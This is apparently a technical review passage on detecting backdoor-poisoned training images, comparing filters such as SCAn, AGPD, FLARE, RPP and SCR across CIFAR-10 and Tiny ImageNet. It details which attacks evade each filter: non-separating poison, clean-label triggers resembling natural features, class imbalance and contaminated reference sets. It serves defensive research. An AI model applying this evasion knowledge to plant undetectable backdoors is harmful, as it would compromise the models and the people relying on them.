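In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues tested two kinds of backdoor that offer no such shortcut. In an all-to-all backdoor, like the next-class one used to test confusion training, the attacker's label depends on the object as well as the trigger. An untargeted backdoor gives the triggered training images random labels. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the success rates of both backdoors stayed below the network's accuracy on clean images throughout the first ten epochs. Grad-CAM no longer highlighted mainly the patch, and disturbances changed the predictions for poisoned images about as much as those for clean ones. With the all-to-all backdoor,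 poisoned and clean images separated visibly in some middle layers but much less in the deep layers, which most filters use.

These results fit the shortcut explanation but don't rule out the other one. A trigger signal that was too strong would obscure the object the network needs to recognise, so training should limit that signal too.

The filters did badly on the all-to-all patch. SCALE-UP caught 20.4% of the poisoned images, and the four other existing filters each caught at most 12%. Confusion training caught 4.1%, although its developers had reported 86.6% for a backdoor of this type. Activation clustering caught two of the 5,000 poisoned images, although Chen and colleagues had used it to find nearly all the poisoned images in a next-digit attack on MNIST at the same poison rate.

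Activation clustering, however, may well have separated the poisoned images from the clean ones and failed because it then discarded the wrong group. It also flagged about 4,500 clean images, which is the number of clean images in one class. A random selection of that size would have included hundreds of poisoned images.

### Detection rates on non-separating poison

How well poisoned and clean samples separate depends partly on the defender's choices. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* shows that separation can weaken at low poison rates and vary between datasets. Even non-separating poison stood out much more clearly in a standard ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters, than in a small ResNet-20, with 270,000.

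*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used silhouette scores to measure how well poisoned and clean samples still separated at the best layer for each attack. The score was 0.53 for a patch, 0.49 for a blended picture and 0.40 for a version of the blended attack designed to reduce separation. On CIFAR-10, this modified version succeeded 66% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the ordinary one. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the modified version succeeded 96% of the time.

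Three comparisons on CIFAR-10 included both versions of the blended picture. Qi and colleagues used the lowest poison rates at which the attacks worked well, Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the whole set, and Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10%. Each table cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, first for the ordinary version and then for the non-separating one.

| Signal | Method | Lowest working rate | 1% | 10% |
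|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups or distances in representation space | Activation clustering | 66% → 0% | | 0% → 0% |
| | Spectral signatures | 92% → 52% | | 28% → 24% |
| | SCAn | 93% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 99.6% → 99% |
| | SPECTRE | 100% → 90% | 99.8% → 83% | |
| Correlations between features | Beatrix | | 96% → 41% | 48% → 5% |
| Abnormal activations across layers | FLARE | | 98% → 1% | |
| Stability under disturbance | STRIP | 14% → 1% | | 61% → 15% |
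| | PSBD | | 92% → 90% | |
| Size of the smallest sufficient mask | Cognitive Distillation | | | 85% → 0% |
| Low loss early in training | Anti-backdoor learning | | | 82% → 0.1% |
| Response to special training | Confusion training | 100% → 96% | 100% → 0% | |
| | ASSET | | | 4% → 97% |
| Gradients with respect to activations | AGPD | | 98% → 97% | 100% → 89% |
| Features that clean samples can't explain | SCR | | 100% → 99% | |

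Early loss and mask size became almost useless for detecting poisoned samples, while the distance-based methods had mixed results. SCAn detected no poisoned samples at the lower poisoning rates but nearly all of them at 10%, probably because its test statistic grows with the number of poisoned samples as well as with the distance between the groups. In a class of about 5,000 clean images, going from 500 to 5,000 poisoned ones multiplies the statistic by about five if the distance stays the same. On Tiny ImageNet, however, SCAn caught only 47% of poisoned samples at the 10% rate.

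SPECTRE performed well on CIFAR-10, but Yang and colleagues had given it the target class and the number of poisoned samples. In Qi and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, it detected none of the poisoned samples that did not separate from clean ones.

A shortage of clean data probably explains why confusion training caught none of the non-separating poison in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. They gave it 30 clean images per class, which is only 300 for CIFAR-10, while its default is 2,000. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 30 per class came to 3,000 and 6,000 images, and the method caught 98.6% and 85.0% of the non-separating poison.

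ASSET's figures are also doubtful. Yuan and colleagues found that it caught 4% of the ordinary poison, while its developers had reported 100% for a similar attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a difference in network design may be responsible. On the non-separating version, ASSET caught 97% of the poison but wrongly flagged 39.5% of clean samples, while PSBD caught 90% and wrongly flagged 21.5%.

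Two recent methods that use clean reference data, AGPD and SCR, caught most of the non-separating poison. At a 1% poisoning rate, AGPD caught 97% of it and SCR caught 99%, though AGPD caught only 89% at a 10% rate. But a filter with a high detection rate can still be unusable if it also flags many clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, with 0.3% of the set poisoned, AGPD caught 293 of the 300 non-separating samples but flagged a third of the clean images, so its precision was below 1%. SCR caught 296 and flagged 0.3% of the clean images, so its precision was about 50%. On CIFAR-10, SCR's precision was about 22%.

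### Clean-label poison that resembles its class

Poisoned samples can also blend in with clean ones when the attacker has not tried to suppress separation. A dirty-label sample's content does not match its label, and this mismatch may show in its representation even if the trigger's signal is weak. In a clean-label sample, only the trigger is abnormal, so a filter has less to detect.

Some clean-label attacks are still easy to find. In Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where the trigger was a faint wave pattern, SPECTRE caught 99% of the poisoned samples and activation clustering caught 99.5%. With the same kind of trigger on GTSRB, SPECTRE caught 39% and activation clustering caught 80%.

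The problem is worse when the trigger resembles a natural feature of the class, as in the Narcissus attack. In *ASSET*, Pan and colleagues tested seven earlier detectors on this attack. Beatrix caught 12% of the poisoned images, and the other six, including SPECTRE and STRIP, caught none. The attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time on models retrained on the filtered data, whichever of the seven detectors was used.

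Yang and colleagues tested another attack of this type, which uses a semantic attribute of the image as its trigger. The poisoned samples made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of the target class, and their representations overlapped with those of the clean samples when plotted. FLARE and AGPD caught none of the poisoned samples, PSBD caught 0.2%, and SCAn didn't identify the target class. Confusion training caught every poisoned sample and SPECTRE caught 97%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, confusion training caught none, while AGPD caught 97% but also flagged 37% of the clean images. Success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a filter can handle this kind of poison.

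### Rare subgroups that look like poison

A filter can also flag clean samples as poisoned when a class contains a small group of them with a distinctive feature. Suppose the class "dog" has 5,000 photographs, and 100 of them show a spotted breed that appears nowhere else in the dataset. These photographs share a label and a conspicuous pattern, and their representations may form a tight group away from those of other dogs. Activation clustering and spectral signatures would then treat them much like poisoned samples.

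We have already seen some evidence of this error. SCAn gave higher scores to people with both baby and adult photographs, and Cognitive Distillation gave small masks to faces with blond hair and heavy make-up. Hou and colleagues observed a related problem while developing FLARE. Clean images often formed small, stable clusters because of features specific to their class, and this interfered with detection. FLARE therefore leaves out the last few layers, where such features are strongest.

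False alarms on unpoisoned data show how often natural variation is enough to trigger a filter. Hou and colleagues report the following rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean images flagged | Tiny ImageNet, clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| SCALE-UP | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Pal and colleagues' masked scaling | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| IBD-PSC | 1.3% | 0.05% |
| Confusion training | 7.9% | 18.7% |
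| FLARE | 0.01% | 2.9% |

SCR looks within each class for a direction shared by the variation that clean reference images can't explain. By default, it discards samples only from classes where this shared shift is unusually strong, and it flags no class on unpoisoned data. Every clean class also has some direction of shared variation, which SCR treats as a backdoor without this screening step. When Yang and colleagues removed the step, SCR still caught nearly all the poison, but its average false positive rate rose from at most 2% to 47% on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on Tiny ImageNet.

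Rare subgroups are too small to account for all of those errors. Another cause, according to Yang and colleagues, is that SCR fits the direction to the images it is inspecting but sets the threshold with other images, which inflates the scores of the inspected ones. Neither paper reports which clean images its filters flagged, so the rates show that filters confuse natural variation with poison, but not how much of the harm falls on unusual members of a class. A defender could estimate this by inspecting the flagged images or by comparing accuracy on known subgroups before and after filtering.

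### Why a trigger cannot be told from a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue from four premises that this confusion is unavoidable unless the defender assumes something about the attack or the data.

1. **A trigger is a feature.** They define a feature as any function that assigns 1 to images with some property and 0 to the rest. "Contains cat ears" is a feature in this sense, and so is "contains a yellow square".
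2. **Finding outliers requires a description of normal data.** Robust statistics can give guarantees because it assumes, for instance, that clean data roughly follow a normal distribution. There is almost no formal description of how photographs are distributed.
3. **A planted trigger can be a plausible feature.** Khaddaj and colleagues added hats to some of the cats in ImageNet and left their labels correct. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the trained model towards "cat".
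4. **Unaltered data can contain a working trigger.** A tennis ball pasted onto an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes the answer "deer" more likely. Nobody planted either feature.

A filter that uses only the dataset can't always distinguish an attack from an accident of collection. Suppose a dataset contains 100 images of cats in hats. The files could be identical whether an attacker planted them or they were collected by chance. The filter has to classify them the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

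The examples show that some triggers resemble natural features, but Khaddaj and colleagues don't prove that every trigger does. Their argument is compatible with Pan and colleagues' use of Le Cam's bound in *ASSET*, which implies that a perfect detector exists if poisoned images never occur naturally. That condition is an assumption about clean data, and the hats violate it.

A stronger objection is that defenders do have outside knowledge. Anyone can see that "speed limit" is the wrong label for a stop sign, even if the dataset makes it look normal. This knowledge helps against dirty-label poison but is of little use against the cats in hats, whose labels are right.

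### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is necessary, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which ties the assumption to the attack's success. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's trigger.

They define strength by what happens when the training set gains one more sample with the feature. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with the feature when exactly *k* other samples with it are in the training set. The output here is the margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the sample's dataset label over the alternatives. The strength is

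s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If *p* samples contain the trigger and each model trains on a random fraction α of the dataset, an average model sees αp of them. The assumption is that at this point the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature shared by *p* samples, by at least some margin δ:

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by noting that a successful backdoor must raise the output from a low value with no poisoned samples to a high value with all *p* of them. The strength must therefore be large somewhere between 0 and *p*, but not necessarily at αp. Suppose there are 500 poisoned samples and the output rises from −2 to 8 over the first 100, then stays level. The average strength is 0.1 over those 100 samples and zero afterwards. A defender who trains on half of the data includes about 250 poisoned samples and measures zero strength.

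The detection method works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each sample *i*, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on *i* from the list of samples they trained on. The weight wᵢⱼ estimates how much including sample *j* raises the output on sample *i*.
3. Search for a group of samples that raise one another's outputs as much as possible.
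4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several group sizes, and give a sample a higher score the more often it ends up in the chosen group.
5. Discard the 10% of samples with the highest scores and retrain.

For a group *G* of *p* samples out of *n*, the quantity to maximise in step 3 is proportional to

(1/p) Σ_{i in G} [ (1/p) Σ_{j in G} wᵢⱼ − (1/(n − p)) Σ_{j not in G} wᵢⱼ ]

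The bracket compares the average influence of the group's members on sample *i* with the average influence of everyone else. Poisoned samples should score highly because they all train the network to respond to the same trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the strongest-feature assumption holds and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the group with the highest value is exactly the set of poisoned samples. But finding that group is intractable in general, and the defender doesn't know *p*. The method therefore starts with random groups and improves each one by swapping samples in and out, so the guarantee no longer applies.

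They tested it on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on triggered test images, so higher accuracy means a weaker backdoor. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned samples don't help a model classify clean ones.

| Filter | Four dirty-label attacks | Two clean-label attacks that weaken ordinary features | Two simpler clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
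| None | 11–50% | 42–76% | 52–72% |
| Activation clustering | 11–49% | 51–83% | 57–73% |
| SPECTRE | 20–45% (two attacks) | 51–81% | 52–77% |
| Spectral signatures | 13–78% | 85–86% | 72–83% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 85–86% | 86% | 71–82% |
| Strongest feature | 83–85% | 84–85% | 84–85% |

The strongest-feature method is the only one that worked on all eight attacks. It outperformed inverse self-paced learning only on the two simpler clean-label attacks, where poisoned samples do help the model with clean ones, and did slightly worse on the other six. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

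### Testing the assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues checked the assumption using their knowledge of which samples were poisoned. They calculated how strongly the true poisoned group influenced each sample and measured how well this identified the poison. The AUROC was at least 0.97 for seven of the eight attacks but only 0.61 for the other, a dirty-label attack with a 5% poison rate. The AUROC was low for this attack because, as in the example above, half of the dataset contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When they trained each network on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

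This repair supports the diagnosis, but a defender would have trouble making it. Khaddaj and colleagues could see that the trigger's strength had vanished because they knew which samples contained the trigger. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several fractions, train a separate set of networks for each, and then decide which result to believe. Even at one minute per network, training 100,000 networks would take a single processor about 69 days.

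The actual filter, which has to search for the group, was less accurate than the test of the assumption, which used the true group. The filter's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. On the attack where it scored 0.74, the true group had given 0.98. Most of the loss therefore came from the search rather than from the assumption.

None of the eight attacks used poisoned samples that fail to separate from clean ones, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on them. An untargeted backdoor should break the assumption. If the labels on triggered images are random, training on one more of them doesn't help the network predict the label of the next, so the trigger has almost no strength by this definition. An all-to-all backdoor should weaken the assumption, because training on a triggered ship mainly helps the network classify other triggered ships.

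Natural features can be strong too. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which each added photograph quickly improves accuracy. In a dataset with no backdoor, some feature is still the strongest, and a filter that always discards 10% of the samples will remove the images that contain it. Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature helps to rank samples, but it can't establish that an attack took place.

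### What "attack-agnostic" can mean

Developers often call a filter attack-agnostic. Yang and colleagues use the term for SCR because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or the poison rate in advance. The term can't mean that the filter works on every attack, because Khaddaj and colleagues' argument rules that out. SCR still assumes that there is a single target class, that its poisoned samples deviate in a common direction, and that the reference images cover most of the ordinary variation.

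Two older filters, activation clustering and SCAn, show how much such assumptions matter. Neither requires the defender to know the trigger. When Yuan and colleagues used a patch to poison 10% of CIFAR-10 with one target class, SCAn caught 96% of the poison and activation clustering caught none, probably because the poisoned samples made up about half of the class. When they used a patch with five target classes, activation clustering caught 97%, because poison made up a smaller share of each target class, and SCAn caught none, because the poisoned classes no longer stood out from the rest.

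## Gradients, multiple layers and clean reference sets, 2023 to 2026

Once attackers could keep poison from showing in the last layer's representations, developers of image filters had to look beyond them. AGPD uses gradients instead, and FLARE combines unusual activations from every layer. RPP and SCR, both from 2026, rely more on clean reference data. RPP uses it to set a threshold, and SCR uses it to estimate what each suspect sample would have looked like without poison. AGPD also needs a few clean images, so FLARE is the only one of the four that works without any.

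### AGPD: the direction of the gradients

A backdoored network gives the same label to a clean speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square, so their representations may end up close together. Yuan and colleagues reason that, because the images are so different, the network must push them in different directions to bring their representations together. Gradients with respect to the activations should reveal those directions even where the representations overlap.

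AGPD computes each feature map's Grad-CAM weight from the network's score for the sample's dataset label. SentiNet used these weights to highlight part of an image, whereas AGPD joins them into one gradient vector per sample and compares the vectors.

For each class, AGPD takes one clean reference image and measures the cosine c₀ between its gradient vector and that of every sample with the same label. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. AGPD then finds the sample whose gradient points furthest from the reference, and measures each sample's cosine c₁ with that one. The spread of the class is

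spread = √(average of (c₀ − c₁)²)

In a clean class, even the furthest sample should point roughly the same way as the reference, so the spread is small. In a poisoned class, the furthest sample is probably poisoned, and the two cosines differ widely. AGPD applies SCAn's outlier rule to the spreads, with the same threshold of e², and uses the layer where a class stands out most. If the attacker has poisoned every class, none stands out, so AGPD uses a fixed spread of 0.3 instead.

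Within a suspicious class, each sample gets a closeness score:

closeness = (1 − c₁) / ((1 − c₁) + (1 − c₀))

A clean sample with c₀ = 0.9 and c₁ = −0.5 scores 1.5/1.6, or 0.94. A poisoned one with c₀ = −0.4 and c₁ = 0.95 scores 0.05/1.45, or 0.03. AGPD removes samples that score below 0.05, finds the new furthest sample and repeats until the class is empty. It then returns to the round by which the score distribution had settled and treats only the samples removed by then as poisoned.

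Gradients separated the two groups better. The silhouette score rose from 0.53 with activations to 0.66 with gradients for a patch, and from 0.49 to 0.70 for a blended picture. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them poisoning 10% of the set, AGPD caught an average of 96.7% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.2% of the clean ones. It caught 97.3% of the poisoned images in an all-to-all patch attack and an average of 97.4% with five target classes. These tests used ten clean images per class, but one per class was enough to catch over 90% of the poisoned images in many attacks.

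Yang and colleagues got much worse results from AGPD at poison rates of mostly 1% to 5%. It caught an average of 71.2% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 43.3% on CIFAR-100. Lower poison rates can't fully explain this, since Yuan and colleagues had caught around 90% in most attacks with only 0.5% of the set poisoned. The type of attack also matters, as AGPD caught none of the poison in three of four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. In one of those three, it flagged 15.7% of the clean images, more than any single class contains, so it must have searched classes that held no poison. Apparently, natural variation can also spread the gradients of a clean class.

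### FLARE: unusual activations from every layer

Activation clustering, SCAn and AGPD examine one label at a time. This suits an attack with one target class, but an untargeted backdoor spreads the poisoned samples across all labels. *FLARE* ignores the labels and clusters the whole dataset at once, so samples that share a trigger can group together.

The first step is to put activations from different layers on a common scale. FLARE uses the mean μ and variance σ² from the batch normalisation layers to convert each activation *a* into the height of the normal curve at that point:

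â = (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²))

With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an activation of 0 becomes 0.40, while 3 and −3 both become about 0.004. Unusually high and low activations therefore both give small values. FLARE keeps the smallest value in each feature map and joins these minimums from all layers into one vector per image.

The rest of the procedure looks for a compact group:

1. Compress the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
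2. Build a tree of clusters with HDBSCAN, which gradually raises the density that a group must have. Loose groups break up early and tight ones survive longer.
3. Measure each cluster's stability as the density at which it splits minus the density at which it first appeared.
4. Drop the last layer, then the last two, and so on, until the larger cluster is stable enough. This is a sign that clean images from different classes have merged into one group.
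5. Split the dataset into two clusters at the root of the tree and discard the more stable one.

The last step assumes that poisoned images, which share a trigger, form a tighter group than the varied clean images.

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. It caught 95.8% to 100% of the poisoned images in seven all-to-all attacks and 80.5% to 100% in seven untargeted attacks, and never flagged more than 0.3% of the clean images. None of the five other filters caught more than 35% in any of the fourteen tests. After filtering and retraining, the success rate of the all-to-all patch attack fell from 83.4% to 0.8%.

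FLARE can fail badly when the split goes wrong, because it discards one of the two clusters entirely. In one test, leaving out step 4 raised the share of clean images flagged from zero to 20%. For a label-consistent attack, raising the stability threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 increased that share from zero to 34%. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 5%, FLARE caught under 1% of the images with sample-specific triggers and flagged half of the clean images.

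### RPP and unequal classes

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but collections of medical scans or road photographs rarely do. Uneven class sizes matter for filters that compare classes or look for a small group within one. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept one class at full size and shrank the others. At a ratio of 200 to 1, this leaves CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in one class and 25 in each of the other nine. The attacker adds triggers to images from the small classes and relabels them as the large class.

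Class imbalance makes backdoor attacks more effective and weakens most filters. On MNIST, the same 18 poisoned images were more effective when the classes were more unequal in size, probably because the network already favours the large class. The table shows the share of poisoned images caught and the share of clean images flagged for a patch attack on CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Equal classes | 2 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
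|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 55.6% / 1.2% | 29.7% / 5.3% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 56.1% / 16.1% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 0% / 0% |
| Confusion training | 93.9% / 8.7% | 75.1% / 12.6% | 0% / 14.0% | 0% / 3.2% |
| ASSET | 89.9% / 17.8% | 53.3% / 31.4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 3.3% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 95.8% / 44.0% | 90.7% / 45.3% | 67.3% / 54.1% |
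| IBD-PSC | 99.4% / 4.5% | 95.3% / 6.8% | 85.4% / 12.0% | 51.7% / 17.8% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 96.7% / 3.2% | 100% / 9.2% | 83.3% / 14.3% |

SCALE-UP flags so many clean images because a network biased towards the large class keeps predicting that class when brightening has washed an image out. For ASSET, most training batches contain no poison, so part of the decline may come from the small number of poisoned images rather than the imbalance itself.

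RPP judges each sample separately, by adding random noise to the image and measuring how much the output probabilities change. If *p* is the vector of probabilities and ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the score is

ΔP(x) = average over ε of maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + ε)|

RPP uses three noisy copies of each image. If their largest changes are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, the image scores 0.03. A low score is suspicious, on the usual assumption that a trigger survives the noise.

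The threshold comes from clean images. With 100 of them and a target false positive rate α of 5%, it is the sixth-lowest clean score. If the clean images and the clean part of the dataset follow the same distribution, and the model treats them alike, the expected false positive rate is at most

α + 1/(n + 1)

where *n* is the number of clean images. In this case the limit is about 6%.

The measured rates often exceeded it. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, they ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%, depending on the imbalance. Choosing 100 clean images at random would give a standard deviation of only about 2.3 percentage points, so the conditions for the guarantee must have failed. One likely reason is that the model was trained on the inspected images but not on the reference images. Another is that the two sets had different class proportions. When Lin and colleagues drew the reference images with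 the same imbalance as the dataset, the rates for this attack fell to between 3.0% and 12.4%.

They also present a certificate that RPP will detect any trigger above a certain size. Let ‖δ‖ be the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The stated condition is

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here *p* is the probability that the network gives the target class when the trigger is present. ζ is an upper bound on the triggered image's score, and the detection threshold serves as the estimate of ζ. *q* is an upper bound on the probability that the network gives the target class to the noisy image without the trigger. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve.

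With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the required size is about 1.6. A nine-pixel patch that raises each of its 27 colour values by 0.7 has a size of about 3.6, so it meets the condition.

However, the published proof establishes the converse, that a triggered image scoring no more than ζ must have a trigger of at least the stated size. Under the proof's assumptions, RPP will therefore miss smaller triggers, but the proof doesn't imply that it will catch larger ones. A defender couldn't check the condition in practice, because doing so requires the trigger and the target class.

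The case for RPP therefore rests on its experiments. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught an average of 94.9% of the poisoned images when classes were equal in size and 59.2% when the class imbalance was 200 to 1. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, it caught 75% to 87% of the poisoned images and flagged 11% to 24% of the clean ones. These results are better than most filters achieve under severe imbalance, but the share of clean images flagged is high.

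### SCR: rebuilding each sample from clean ones

SCR uses clean images to remove the natural variation that can hide a trigger. Suppose each image is represented by two numbers, and dogs vary along the first. Two clean reference dogs lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A clean dog at (7, 0.5) and a poisoned image at (7, 4) are both away from the class average of (5, 0). But a mixture of 30% of the first reference and 70% of the second lies at (7, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5) for the clean dog and (0, 4) for the poisoned image, so only the suspicious part remains.

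For a sample with representation *h* and clean references hⱼ from the same class, SCR finds the weights αⱼ that minimise

‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ²

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The λ term discourages SCR from relying on a single reference. The residual is whatever the mixture fails to explain:

r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ

A large residual may only mean that the references include no similar image, so SCR looks for a shift that many residuals share. It models the residuals in each class as a mixture of two normal distributions, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift *u*:

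p(r) = (1 − π)N(0, I) + πN(u, I)

Expectation-maximisation, which SCAn also uses, estimates *u* and the share π of shifted samples. The strength of the shift in a class is ‖u‖/√d, where *d* is the number of dimensions. SCR searches a class only if its strength exceeds the median of all classes by more than ten times the median absolute deviation. It scores each sample there by how far its residual extends along the shift:

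score = (u/‖u‖) · r

To set the threshold, SCR rebuilds each reference image from the other references and scores its residual in the same way. With 30 references per class and a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the references' average score.

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. SCR's average true positive rate was above 99.5% on all three datasets, and its average false positive rate was below 2%. The lowest true positive rate in any test was 98.2%, for a patch attack on CIFAR-10. Averages were similar across four network designs.

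The false positives fall on very few classes. SCR wrongly flagged an average of 2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, or nearly 1,000. If they all come from the target class, SCR discards about a fifth of that class's clean images. For the source-specific attack, it flagged 5.9% of all clean images, which would be more than half of the target class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class after filtering and retraining averaged 93.0%, compared with 95.3% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned samples. This loss is small, and a network trained on the original clean dataset scored only 92.8%.

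### What the clean images contribute

Yang and colleagues' comparison also gives some evidence on how much clean data helps. Seven of the nine filters had 30 clean images per class, while FLARE and SPECTRE had none. SAM-Beatrix runs Beatrix on a network trained to strengthen the backdoor's effect on activations. Each cell shows the average share of poisoned images caught and the average share of clean images flagged.

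| Filter | Clean images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | No | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% |
| SPECTRE | No, but told class and count | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| SCAn | Yes | 40.0% / 0% | 65.9% / 0% | 65.7% / 0% |
| PSBD | Yes | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% |
| AGPD | Yes | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% |
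| Beatrix | Yes | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| Confusion training | Yes | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% |
| SAM-Beatrix | Yes | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% |
| SCR | Yes | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

SPECTRE came second on CIFAR-10 without any clean images, but the researchers had to supply the number of samples to discard. FLARE, which had neither clean images nor such information, came last on Tiny ImageNet and second to last on CIFAR-10. This suggests that clean images are valuable partly because they can replace knowledge that a defender lacks. SCR, for example, uses them to set the number of samples to discard.

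Clean images are clearly not enough, though, since six other filters had as many as SCR and each failed on some attacks. The comparison can't isolate the value of the images, because the method varies along with the data. Yang and colleagues' tests of SCR's components are more informative because the clean set stays the same. Subtracting the average of the references, instead of a mixture fitted to each sample, reduced the share of poison caught on Tiny ImageNet from 99.8% to 44.4%. Subtracting the single nearest reference caught none, and using the length of the residual instead of its direction caught 25.5%.

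SCR did worse with very few references, because they covered too little of the natural variation to give a reliable threshold. Its true positive rate levelled off at around 30 references per class, but adding more continued to reduce false positives. AGPD can work with one reference per class because it needs only a direction to compare against.

### SAGE: starting from verified poison

An expert who examines images closely enough to certify some as clean may also find poisoned ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both the clean and the poisoned images. By default, its filter starts from 22 verified CIFAR-10 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

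So few examples can't train a classifier, so SAGE compares images by similarity. It takes representations from a network trained separately on CIFAR-100, which has never seen the poison. SAGE therefore measures no response from a model trained on the suspect data, unlike the other filters here. If sim(i, j) is the cosine between the representations of suspect image *i* and verified image *j*, and gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, the score is

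score = Σⱼ exp(τ sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sim(i, j))

where τ controls how much weight the most similar images get. SAGE discards any image that scores at least 0.5. The clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones by ten to one, so a suspect has to resemble the poison noticeably more closely. If τ is 13, for instance, its cosine with the poisoned examples must be about 0.18 higher than with the clean ones.

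Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoor attacks that poisoned 10% of the target class, which is 1% of CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

| Attack | No filter | SPECTRE | Confusion training | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% (95%) | 12% (90%) | 10% (91%) | 5% (54%) | 13% (93%) |
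| Patch on selected images | 90% (95%) | 90% (94%) | 81% (95%) | 7% (55%) | 27% (95%) |
| Blended picture on selected images | 94% (95%) | 56% (94%) | 57% (94%) | 10% (46%) | 46% (95%) |
| Wave on selected images | 94% (95%) | 76% (94%) | 76% (95%) | 7% (49%) | 34% (94%) |

In the last three attacks, the attacker chooses the images that will teach the backdoor most effectively. FLARE appears to stop every attack, but the retrained model misclassifies about half of ordinary images, so few owners would use it. SAGE offers the best balance on these three, but the backdoor still works 27% to 46% of the time, which is a serious problem.

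Class coverage mattered more than the number of verified images. In separate tests on attacks that target one test image and use no trigger, SAGE discarded about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean set was balanced across classes, compared with about 1,500 to 2,200 when the set was a random sample.

The main difficulty is finding the first two poisoned images. At a poison rate of 1%, an expert would have to examine about 200 random images on average to find two, without mistaking them for clean ones. Han and colleagues did not test what happens when a poisoned image gets into the verified clean set.

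### When the clean set is contaminated

A defender with no trusted source has to take reference images from the suspect dataset. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, 100 randomly chosen images will include at least one poisoned image 63% of the time. The risk is higher for a filter that needs 30 images per class. If 10% of the target class is poisoned, 30 random images from it will include three poisoned ones on average, and the chance of drawing none is about 4%.

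In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng and colleagues found that all five defences they tested performed far worse once a little under 1% of the supposedly clean reference set was poisoned. Inspecting the images is not a dependable remedy, since professional annotators in the same study missed over 86% of the clean-label poison, as Han and colleagues note.

Some filters tolerate more contamination in their clean sets. SCAn tolerated up to 17%, and Beatrix tolerated five poisoned images among 30. A filter's tolerance depends on which statistics it takes from its clean set. RPP's threshold is the sixth-lowest of 100 scores, and poisoned images should score lowest. Five poisoned images would therefore lower the threshold only to the lowest clean score, but a sixth would lower it into the range of poisoned scores, and RPP would miss most of the poison.

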